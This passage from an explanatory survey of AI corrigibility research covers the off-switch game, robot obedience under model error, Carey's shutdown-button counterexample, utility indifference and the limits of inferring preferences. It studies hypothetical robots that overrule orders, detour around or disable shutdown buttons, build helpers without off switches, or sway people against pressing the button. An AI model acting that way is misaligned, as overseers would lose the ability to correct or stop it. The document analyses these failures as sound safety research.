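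Russell's remedy is to give every logically possible preference a nonzero probability. This is easy when the only unknown is the price of a paperclip, but harder when Harriet may care about things that nobody thought to include. In 2019, he knew of no working robot that could allow for an unlimited number of such things.

### People who err in one direction

Noisy rationality treats wrong refusals and wrong approvals alike, though many people lean one way. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the noisily rational rule. In their version the robot may have any belief about U, and it summarises that belief and the human's reliability in five numbers:

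- the probability that the action is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
- the probability that the human decides correctly if it is good;
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

Asking differs from acting only when she refuses, so the comparison between them is simple. The robot acts without asking when

Pr(good) × Pr(she refuses, if good) × average gain > Pr(bad) × Pr(she refuses, if bad) × average harm

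The original hotel has a 60 per cent chance of an average gain of 30 and a 40 per cent chance of an average harm of 20. If Harriet is cautious, rejecting every bad hotel but also half the good ones, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 and the right side is 0.4 × 1 × 20 = 8, so Robbie books without asking. If she is easy-going, approving every good hotel and half the bad ones, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4, so Robbie asks. Robbie therefore bypasses Harriet when she is more careful about harm and consults her when she approves half the bad hotels. If its numbers are right, this gives her the best result on average in both cases.

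The five numbers are not always sufficient for analysing the game, although Wängberg and his co-authors regard them as both necessary and sufficient. The calculation assumes that her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how good a good plan is, or how bad a bad one is. Suppose the good hotels that cautious Harriet refuses are always the ones worth less than 30. All five numbers stay the same, but the hotels she approves are now worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.3 × 45 = 13.5. Booking is worth only 10, so Robbie should ask. Noisily rational people also break this assumption, because they make most of their mistakes when little is at stake.

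Standard game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and his co-authors model a mistaken human as a rational player who wants the exact opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive. It doesn't change the calculations, because the human has only two options, so she takes the worse one whenever she fails to choose the better. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot in this version never learns what the human prefers, although learning was the point of assistance games.

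### The assumptions behind the theorem

Written out in full, the strict incentive in Theorem 1 requires a good deal of Harriet, of Robbie and of the situation they are in:

- Harriet has a definite value for the action, knows what it is, and understands what Robbie proposes to do.
- She lets the action go ahead exactly when that value is zero or more. Theorem 2 allows noisy errors, but Robbie must then know how noisy she is and have a belief in the shape of a bell curve.
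- Robbie knows that she decides in this way.
- Robbie maximises her expected utility, and has no other goal.
- Robbie's belief gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.
- Robbie receives her decision without error, carries it out, and does only what it proposed.
- Asking is free. It takes no time that matters and doesn't change what she wants.
- Switching off is worth the same whether Harriet or Robbie does it, and no harm follows from waiting for her to decide. A car in the middle of a freeway would fail this condition.
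- There is one human, one robot and one action to decide on, and they decide once.
- Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information about U.

The assumption about her choices matters most, because without it waiting may be worse for her than acting, however uncertain Robbie is. The assumption about Robbie's belief makes waiting strictly better than the alternatives, rather than only as good. People actually receive the calculated gain of 8 on average only if Robbie's belief also matches the real distribution of U, as the formal model assumes.

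Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors name the last two items on the list as limits of their analysis. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, also notes that the original game is played only once, and studies repeated rounds in which asking carries a penalty and the robot knows things the human doesn't. The restriction to one source of information matters because a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this restriction as a separate condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. The 2016 paper left sequences of decisions and the effects of misspecification to future work.

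## Wrong models of the human bring back disobedience (2017)

In the off-switch game, the robot decides only once, and its uncertainty about the human is given in advance. A working robot would have to learn about her from her orders, and it might learn the wrong thing. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. They proved that a robot with a correct model of an imperfect human gains by sometimes disobeying her. They also found that a robot with an incorrect model can do worse than one that follows every order.

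### What obedience costs

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human orders an action at every step, and the robot carries out either that action or another one. As in CIRL, the human and robot share the reward, but only the human knows θ. Every action has numerical features, such as a hotel's price and its distance from the station, and the reward is the sum of these features weighted by θ. To keep the analysis simple, the researchers assumed that no choice affects later ones.

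The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average reward from what it does minus the average reward from what the human ordered. A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

Suppose Nora now tells her robot each morning which drink to make. Her favourite is still worth 2 units to her and the other drink 0, and she asks for the wrong one on about 12 per cent of mornings. A robot that always obeys gives her an average of 1.76 units a morning. A robot that has learned her taste always makes her favourite, whatever she asks for, and gives her 2. Its advantage over the obedient robot is 0.24 units a morning, and it follows her orders 88 per cent of the time.

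Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot acts on the mean of its posterior over θ, as a CIRL robot does when it works alone. Following the order is always one of its options, so its expected advantage over obeying is never negative. This expectation is again based on the robot's own beliefs, and Nora receives the same advantage on average only if the robot's assumptions about her are correct.

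They also proved that this robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. A rational human's order rules out every θ under which some other action would have been better. The action she ordered most recently is therefore the best one under every remaining θ, and so under their mean. A human who makes mistakes will eventually give an order that conflicts with what the robot has learned about her, and the robot will overrule it.

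The robot has more to gain from a human who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what she wants. If Nora asked for the wrong drink on 38 per cent of mornings, the robot's advantage would eventually reach 0.76. But each order would multiply its odds by only 1.6, compared with 7.4 before.

### Features the robot lacks

These theorems assume that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose Nora never makes a mistake, and likes coffee in the morning and after lunch but tea in the evening. The robot has no feature for the time of day. It assumes that she has a single favourite and that she asks for the wrong drink 12 per cent of the time. After two requests for coffee and one for tea on the first day, it puts the odds at 7.4 to 1 that she prefers coffee, so it ignores her evening request for tea and makes coffee. Each further day like this multiplies the odds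 by 7.4.

The robot is soon almost certain that it is correcting one order in three, with a gain of 2 each time, so it expects an advantage of 0.67 per drink. In fact Nora loses 2 every evening, and the actual advantage is −0.67.

Milli and colleagues studied this kind of error in simulations with ten actions, ten features and a noisily rational human. They drew the weights and features at random from bell curves and set the human's error-proneness, β, to 2. Their robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the value that makes the human's orders so far most probable, with no prior. With the correct ten features, the robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage approached the maximum possible. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

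A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less than it would have with the correct model, and its advantage could become negative. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct model, but its advantage stayed positive and still approached the maximum.

An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the mug, does little harm because the reward space still contains the person's true reward function, which gives mug colour a weight of zero. With enough orders, the robot's estimate approaches that function. Until then, the robot can also use the extra feature to explain an order, so it is less likely to treat the order as a mistake. If a relevant feature is missing, the reward space no longer contains the true function. The robot then has to explain the person's choices by the features it knows or by her mistakes, and either explanation can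 lead it to overrule her.

Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. However, Hadfield-Menell pointed out in his interview with Filan that a robot that considers more possible rewards needs more information from people before it becomes useful. He gave Facebook as a real example of a missing feature, since it could measure how much people engaged with the site but not how much they regretted doing so. When designers are unsure they have found the relevant features, he favours plain obedience, at least for a long initial period. He thought driving was probably understood well enough for a car to decide for itself when to defer.

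### Misjudging how often people err

A robot may have the right features and still be wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that this error doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does. If the person is noisily rational, the probability of an order depends on θ divided by β. A robot that assumes a β of 4 when the true value is 2 therefore infers weights twice as large as it would with the correct value, but doubling every weight doesn't change which action scores highest.

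The optimal robot lacks this protection because it also has a prior, and β determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior. For example, a robot starts out 90 per cent sure that Nora prefers tea, and she then orders coffee twice. If the robot assumes that 12 per cent of her orders are mistakes, it now thinks she probably prefers coffee, and it makes coffee. If it assumes 38 per cent, it is only 23 per cent sure that she prefers coffee, and it makes tea. A maximum-likelihood robot makes coffee in both cases, because at either error rate two orders for coffee are more probable from someone who prefers coffee.

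The "optimal" robot is therefore optimal only if its model is correct. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may do better with an approximation that tolerates errors, but the maximum-likelihood robot tolerates errors only in β. If Nora orders coffee because the tea tin is empty, her choices don't follow the noisily rational pattern, and both robots reach the wrong conclusion. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not noisily rational and leave other models to future work.

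### A trial period

The maximum-likelihood robot has another property that can help it notice a missing feature. Suppose Harriet can choose between hotels at 100, 150 and 200 dollars a night. She prefers the one at 150 because it is quiet, and tells Robbie to book it. If price is the only feature Robbie knows, it cannot make sense of this order. The cheapest hotel is best if she likes to save money, and the most expensive is best if she likes to spend it. If she doesn't care about price, all three tie.

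Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if at least one θ in the robot's reward space makes the ordered action the best one. A robot that acts on an estimate of θ will never follow a dominated order, even if that order is its first. They proved that a maximum-likelihood robot follows any undominated first order, provided its estimated weights can be large enough. The optimal robot might refuse such an order because its prior can outweigh the evidence from a single order.

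A maximum-likelihood robot that would often refuse a first order is therefore probably missing features. Milli and colleagues turned this into a check:

1. During a trial period, which they call a "burn-in", the robot follows every order.
2. It treats each of these orders as if it were the first, estimates θ from that order alone, and records whether it would have obeyed.
3. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. Otherwise it goes on following orders.

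They tested the check with a trial of ten orders. The robot with the check earned more than the robot without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

The check would not help Nora with her evening tea. She has only two drinks to choose from, and a single order for either one makes sense because someone who prefers that drink would order it. Her orders conflict with the robot's model only when taken together, but the check tests each one separately.

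The check works best when there are many actions and the robot knows few features. If the robot knows only one feature, at most two of ten actions can ever be best, so most orders that depend on something else will look wrong. If it knows nine randomly drawn features, every one of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked just one of the ten features in the simulation would pass the check.

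### A plus sign instead of a minus sign

The mistyped sign in Carey's game is a more serious error. The robot is uncertain about θ but assumes the reward formula is correct. The formula has the wrong sign with probability 0.1; otherwise it is correct. Independently, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot knows these odds.

The robot can choose a safe option, always worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. In the faulty formula, the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

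| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky option, according to the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The human knows θ and tells the robot which option to take. The robot assumes that she picks the better option, with a less than 1 per cent chance that she picks at random instead. If the robot's formula is correct, an order to take the safe option shows that θ is almost certainly 1, and the robot obeys.

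Under the faulty formula, the risky option is better for both values of θ. The robot therefore treats an order to take the safe option as a random slip, equally likely for either value, and learns nothing about θ from it. It takes the risky option and expects a reward of 28, the average of 2 and 54.

In 5 per cent of games (0.1 × 0.5), the formula is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these, which contributes −2.5 to the average value of the game. She can never receive more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of games contribute at most 1.9. The average value is therefore negative whatever orders she gives, and it is −1.05 if she always asks for the option that is better for her.

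The total is negative because of the numbers Carey chose. If fewer than about 6 per cent of robots had the fault, a human who gave the right orders would gain on average. But her orders make no difference in the games where she loses 50, however rare those games are.

Milli and colleagues' guarantee that disobedience never lowers expected reward assumes that the robot's posterior over θ is correct, so it doesn't protect the human from the faulty robot. That robot interprets every order through the wrong formula, so further orders would not correct its error.

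### Adding a shutdown button

Carey then tried to fix the game by adding a shutdown button. On its way to the risky option, the robot passes through a state in which the human can tell it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0 to her. In the simplest version, the robot treats this command as more advice. The faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on, so it ignores the command and the human still loses 50.

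In the next version, the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe option and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. She receives 1 from a robot with the correct formula and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can raise this to 1.45 by ordering the risky option when θ is 0 and shutting the robot down only when θ is 1. She doesn't need to know in advance which robots are faulty, because she can identify a faulty robot when it ignores her first order.

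The hard-coded button no longer protects the human if the robot can reach the risky option without passing through the button state. The faulty robot doesn't expect a deliberate shutdown, because it thinks the human also wants the risky option. But it allows for a small chance that she will shut it down by mistake. The robot bypasses the button state because doing so removes that chance and has no downside for it. The shutdown code still works, but the human can't use it, and the expected loss is 2.5 again.

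A large reward for shutting down would remove the motive for the detour. In the version of the paper published in 2018, Carey sets this reward at 100, far more than the robot could get any other way. Both the faulty robot and the robot with the correct formula now head for the button state and shut themselves down. The human neither gains nor loses anything, so the game is worth 0.

### Utility indifference

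A more careful way to set the reward is utility indifference, which compensates a machine for being shut down just enough that it has no reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (2010), in which Armstrong imagined someone ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. An intelligent machine would take control of the explosives first. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, seizing them would only complicate its plan. Its designers would need to be able to adjust its utility function, but they would not need to understand its goals.

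Soares and colleagues worked out a version for a shutdown button. Let N be the machine's utility function for normal work, and S a utility function that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the machine receives N. If someone does, it receives S + f, where

f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

Suppose the machine expects 10 units from normal work and 3 from shutting down. Then f is 7, and adding it to the shutdown reward means the machine expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that such a machine shuts down when told to and would not give up any normal reward to change the probability of a press.

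They also showed that this indifference has two bad effects. The first is that the machine may build other machines without working off switches. Suppose it is about to build a helper, and adding a working off switch would reduce normal work by 0.01 units. Without the switch, the helper would carry on after a shutdown, and S would fall from 3 to −1,000. But f would rise to 1,010 to compensate, so the machine's expected value if someone pressed the button would still be 10. With the switch it would be 9.99, so the machine leaves the switch out.

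The second is that the machine has a reason to press its own button when it is unlucky. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the machine only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] is 10. The compensation then raises the value of a press to 10 as well, so the machine's overall expected value is 10. If it could not reach the button, it might plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press the button for it.

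Carey tested a simpler version, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the robot, once in the button state, expects to gain from carrying on. The robot then has no reason to resist shutdown at the button, but it may still have a reason to avoid the button state. If the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the faulty robot passes through the button state, the human can shut it down, and the game is worth 0.9 again. If the detour raises its reward by 0.01, the robot takes it and the human can lose 50. Carey thought a small gain was just as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the button's parts.

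He also considered keeping the robot exactly indifferent between facing the button and avoiding it. But then nothing determines which it will do. If the designers let the human settle every tie, the robot defers to her whenever it could shut down, and loses the benefit of making its own decisions.

Later designs dealt with some of these problems. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe causal indifference, which makes the machine plan both for receiving a shutdown command and for not receiving one, while ignoring any influence it has over which happens. Because it prepares for both, it has a reason to give its helpers working off switches, but it has no particular reason to keep the human well informed. A design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) meets six demands, but only under three formal conditions, in a favourable environment and with certain physical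 safeguards. More recently, Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, split the utility function into five ranked parts, including separate parts for deferring to people and for preserving their access to the switch.

### Two actions with one name

Milli and colleagues' trial period could catch the sign error in a repeated version of Carey's game. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe option, which is never best under the faulty formula. The robot would find that the formula couldn't explain her orders, so it would keep following them.

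Carey objected that the check would miss other errors. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions, one good and one bad, as a single action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot records each order as the combined action. This matches its prediction, so the robot passes the check. But whenever it chooses the combined action for itself, it performs the bad one.

For example, Nora may always order decaffeinated coffee because caffeine gives her palpitations, while the robot's software lists both the decaffeinated and the ordinary tin as "coffee", so her orders fit its model perfectly. Once the trial is over, the robot makes her coffee from the ordinary tin every morning. If the good action were shutting down, the same error would let a harmful robot ignore shutdown commands permanently.

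The check compares the human's orders with the robot's predictions. Because the robot describes both in its own terms, the check cannot detect a difference that those terms leave out.

### How much has to be right

People need a shutdown button when something else has already failed. Carey argued that it therefore shouldn't depend on a correct prior, a correct reward function and a correct classification of actions, since any of these may be what has failed. He proposed a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could ideally verify rigorously. The rest of the robot should

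1. let the module override its actions when someone gives a shutdown command;
2. have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
3. have some small incentive to keep it.

All three should hold even if the robot's prior, reward function or set of actions is wrong. In *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the research, which it had supported, and presented the module as an additional line of defence for machines that learn their goals.

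Engineers could verify the module's code, but the second and third requirements concern the incentives of the rest of the robot, which may be faulty. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that if programmers add a shutdown function to a machine that still searches for ways to make paperclips, and the machine can rewrite its own code, it has a reason to delete the function. Soares and colleagues compare such additions to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a machine that never has an incentive to resist. Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a system within the CIRL framework that met his requirements, but he didn't describe one.

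Defenders of CIRL can reply that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Someone who had advised on the project made this point in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter called misspecification a real problem and conceded that some methods "are more fragile than others". But as far as they knew, the researchers behind CIRL had never believed that it would keep a robot correctable under Carey's assumptions.

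Carey accepts that some part of the system must work for the button to work, so the disagreement is about how much of it must. A defender could repair his example by making the robot uncertain about the sign as well. Suppose the faulty robot allowed a 1 per cent chance that its formula had the wrong sign, and expected the human to pick the worse option once in 200 orders. An order to take the safe option would then raise the probability of a sign error to about one half, because the human would have good reason to give that order if the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and would otherwise give it only by mistake. The robot would expect to lose about 11 by taking the risky option, so it would obey.

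This repair works only for errors the designer has thought of, so it doesn't help with Nora's two tins of coffee. Carey argues that a robot protected in this way would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible values. Programmers would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors.

A shutdown module also depends on more than its own code. Carey and Everitt proved that a machine with an off switch leaves the human no worse off on average than a neutral outcome if three conditions hold:

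- the machine and any helpers it has built always shut down when she tells them to;
- she always tells it to shut down when carrying on would be worse for her than stopping;
- stopping it does her no harm on average.

In Carey's game, the human can easily meet the second condition because she knows θ and sees where the robot is heading. The third holds because shutting down is worth 0. Outside the game, both conditions can fail. A sleepy passenger in a fast car may not notice the danger, and stopping the car on a motorway may hurt her. A machine might also talk a person out of pressing the button, or make itself so indispensable that stopping it would seriously harm them.

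The second and third conditions also refer to what is truly good for her. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that meets all three conditions whenever possible, but a designer would need her true utility function to apply it directly. They point out that a designer who had that function could build a machine to maximise it, and would have much less need for a switch.

The module still requires less of its designers than the off-switch theorem does. Engineers can test whether a command reaches the motors without knowing Nora's taste in drinks, but they can't test in the same way whether the robot has a reason to avoid the command, because that depends on its reward function and beliefs. A verified module therefore protects people from a robot that misunderstands what they want, unless the misunderstanding gives the robot both a reason and a way to get around the module.

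## Behaviour alone does not reveal what people want (2017–2018)

Every robot described so far got its model of humans from its designers, and many of the failures began with a mistake in that model. A robot might avoid such mistakes by watching people and learning both what they want and how their wants lead to their actions, including the errors they tend to make. Videos, books and website logs contain plenty of evidence. But a want and an error can produce the same action, and more evidence of the same kind may never show which one caused it.

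### What an observer can miss

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described three things a robot can misunderstand about a person: the actions open to her, the information she has, and her long-term plans. They thought IRL was a promising way for machines to learn human values, but they worried about what it would infer from a faulty model.

If a robot believes that a person can do something she can't, it will treat her not doing it as a choice. The example of Nora's empty tea tin shows this error. A robot that learns from video must also decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of two pilots, one of whom hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what happened in his mind beforehand, which the video doesn't show. Any software that labels the blow as an action, or leaves it out, therefore relies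 on an assumption about whether it reveals his values.

A robot can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A person who keeps forgetting her passwords also behaves much like someone who enjoys resetting them.

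### Nine days of putting it off

Steinhardt and Evans worked through one human bias in detail. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for an immediate reward of −1, or relaxes, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she delayed. She can't get R if she hasn't done the work by the end of the ninth day. She relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth. An IRL program tries to infer R from her behaviour.

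They compared two human models. The "Optimal" model assumes that Alice is noisily rational and estimates from her behaviour how often she errs. A noisily rational person who cared about the task would start on the first day, because waiting only shrinks the reward. After Alice relaxes for six days, the model is very confident that R is too small to justify the work, meaning that she doesn't care about finishing. If she did care but randomly failed to start on, say, one morning in three, the chance of her waiting six mornings in a row would be about 1 in 729.

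Then she does the work on the ninth day. A careful person would have done it on the first day if she cared about it, and never if she didn't. The model can explain her choices only by treating them as mostly random, so its estimate of R returns to roughly where it began.

The other model allows for Alice being a hyperbolic discounter, someone who gives far more weight to today than to the days just after it. Suppose finishing is worth 4 to her, the reward arrives two days after the work, and she divides both the effort and the reward by one plus the number of days until each comes. Working today then feels worth 4/3 − 1 = 0.33, while working tomorrow feels worth 4/4 − 1/2 = 0.5. She decides to work tomorrow, but the next morning the calculation comes out the same and she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, and 0.33 is better than nothing, so she works. Because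 it allows for this habit, the model never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

The difference matters most before the deadline. On the sixth evening, a robot with the Optimal model might clear the paper from Alice's calendar, predicting that this would please her. The better model avoids this mistake because Steinhardt and Evans already knew about hyperbolic discounting and included it. The program only estimated how strongly Alice discounts the future.

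### Good predictions from a wrong theory

A robot with a wrong model of what a person wants can still predict her actions well, so a designer cannot rely on bad predictions to reveal the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on the hundredth. The theory that she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. The theory that she is working towards the goal could be right every time, but a small error about how her plan works might bring it below 99 per cent. A program that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong theory. If a short cut to the goal appeared, the program would predict that she would ignore it.

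The available data make this worse. Many websites hold short records of many people, and these records rarely show a plan from beginning to end. Others follow the same person for years, but only online. Their logs might show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam she passed or the internship it led to.

A correct account of the underlying mechanism can still predict less accurately than a cruder one. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to expect someone who understands the student's goal to also predict details better, such as which notes the student reads, but they point to a precedent from language research. Linguistic theory gives sentences a tree structure, yet the programs that best predicted the next word mostly treated a sentence as a plain sequence.

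Their hardest case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. Perhaps he is in denial about his health, or thinks he would relapse whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones. Most people would still say a robot helping Bob shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments, because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would not produce the same answer even with unlimited data.

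Some researchers propose learning only from choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This approach assumes that reflection brings people's choices closer to their values. It would help with Bob only if reflection also ended his denial.

### A complete record of a person

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had raised many of the same points earlier on his blog. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he asks what would remain difficult if data and computing power were unlimited. He imagines a table that lists what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which he considered wide open, is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

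A robot with the table could predict the person's decisions perfectly, and so could copy them. But people hope that AI will make better decisions than they do. To improve on her decisions, the robot has to know which of them are mistakes. A model of her errors provides this information, and Christiano writes that it "isn't an afterthought".

Ordinary machine learning can't supply the error model, because it improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, and here the predictions are already perfect. Suppose the table shows that Nora will drink coffee at nine this evening and then lie awake until two. It doesn't show whether the coffee is a treat she thinks worth the lost sleep or a mistake she makes every night.

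Christiano also doubted that designers could write the error model by hand. Most existing error models add random noise to rational choice, whereas human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He expected that fully describing how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as fully describing their behaviour. He thought cognitive science might help, but would more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

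Goal inference can still work for modest uses such as driving from one place to another, where people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. Christiano thought the same method would probably fail for designing a city or running a company. He still called goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and wanted its researchers to pay more attention to human mistakes.

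### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their robot, like Christiano's, already knows the person's complete policy π, the action she takes in every possible situation. It tries to split π into her reward function R and her planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

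Their first theorem states that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Nora's behaviour is therefore consistent with her wanting anything at all, provided that the robot considers a strange enough account of how she acts.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, which is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The same actions may also be optimal under two reward functions in one environment but not in another. A robot can tell these reward functions apart by watching someone who acts optimally in enough environments. Observing more environments need not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because the person's policy π already covers every situation the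 robot could observe.

The essay *Humans have no values* uses a simple machine to illustrate the problem. The machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another. Perhaps it values the first button and the switch makes it malfunction. Perhaps the switch changes what it values, or it only ever wanted to do as the switch directs. Even someone who had read its whole program could describe it in any of these ways.

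A sensible explanation for Nora's evening coffee is that she likes coffee, likes sleep more, and doesn't think ahead. This explanation is a planner-reward pair. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would fit her behaviour equally well. They use a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever she would do in a situation and 0 to anything else, and a greedy planner p_g that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

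| Pair | What it implies about Nora | What a robot maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She follows her routine regardless, and nothing matters to her | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
| (p_g, R_π) | She is perfectly rational, and her routine is exactly what she wants | Keep her to the routine, sleepless nights included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She always picks what she likes least, and hates her routine | Stop her from doing whatever she usually does |

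### Half of the worst possible loss

If every reward function might be the true one, no policy is safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann took their bound on the possible loss from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of machines whose observed reward signal may be wrong.

To see how the bound works, suppose a robot serves Nora 100 drinks, each either coffee or tea. Each drink is worth 1 to her if it is the kind she prefers and 0 if it isn't, and the robot has no usable information about which she prefers. If it serves c coffees, its regret is 100 − c if she prefers coffee and c if she prefers tea. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The maximum regret is 100, when every drink is the wrong one, so no policy can guarantee regret below half the maximum.

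The general proof pairs every environment with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the error in the signal changes so that the robot observes the same things. The robot therefore behaves the same way in both environments. Its total true rewards in the two always add up to the number of steps, so any gain in one is matched by a loss in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the reward signal with human behaviour. They treat a person's policy as a corrupted version of the best policy for her true reward function. If the robot assumes nothing about her rationality, the corruption could take any form.

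The bound concerns what people could get, regardless of what the robot expects. It is also a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that no one has ever had. It does not estimate how much a typical robot would lose. Later theorems about the size of inference errors addressed that question.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the degenerate pairs instead of removing them, even though the pairs look contrived. Such a preference is often the standard remedy for theorems of this kind.

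They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. In every compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A degenerate pair is that program plus a few extra lines, so it is about as short as a compatible pair can be.

They also show that favouring simpler explanations doesn't reliably distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In Nora's case, the reversed pair implies that she dislikes coffee, dislikes sleep even more, and acts as a short-sighted person with the opposite tastes would. A robot that believed this would try to keep her awake.

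The two programs differ by little more than two minus signs. If each sign adds one bit, and the robot halves its prior for every extra bit, the program with the extra signs starts with a quarter of the other's weight. More observation cannot change that ratio, because both programs predict the same actions. The shorter program is not guaranteed to be the true one, since the difference in length comes from the programming language and is not evidence about Nora.

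The choice of language can even make the true pair the simplest. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one or into its negative. How short the program must be is a matter of judgement, and nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language. But a designer would already have to know the true pair to rig the language in its favour.

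A further claim, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for it:

- A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine.
- Judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person over time, so a sensible pair includes choices that the behaviour itself doesn't determine.
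- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts wants from actions.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If Nora's brain computes something like a reward and then plans badly for it, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain the sensible pair, which would make the conjecture false. Even then, the reversed pair would be nearly as short, so the robot could not rely on simplicity to decide whether to protect her sleep or disturb it.

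Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A robot could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the pair in which Nora wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy. The robot could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but it should allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

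### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a robot might learn more from how a person reaches a decision than from the decision itself. In their poker example, Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds an unlikely pair of tens. Alice calls. She may want to win money, and have concluded from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is rational under either reward function, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

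If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But the code would show what she wants only if the part labelled as an estimate of winning actually is that estimate. Neurons have no labels, so a robot that studied Alice's brain would first have to work out what each part represents.

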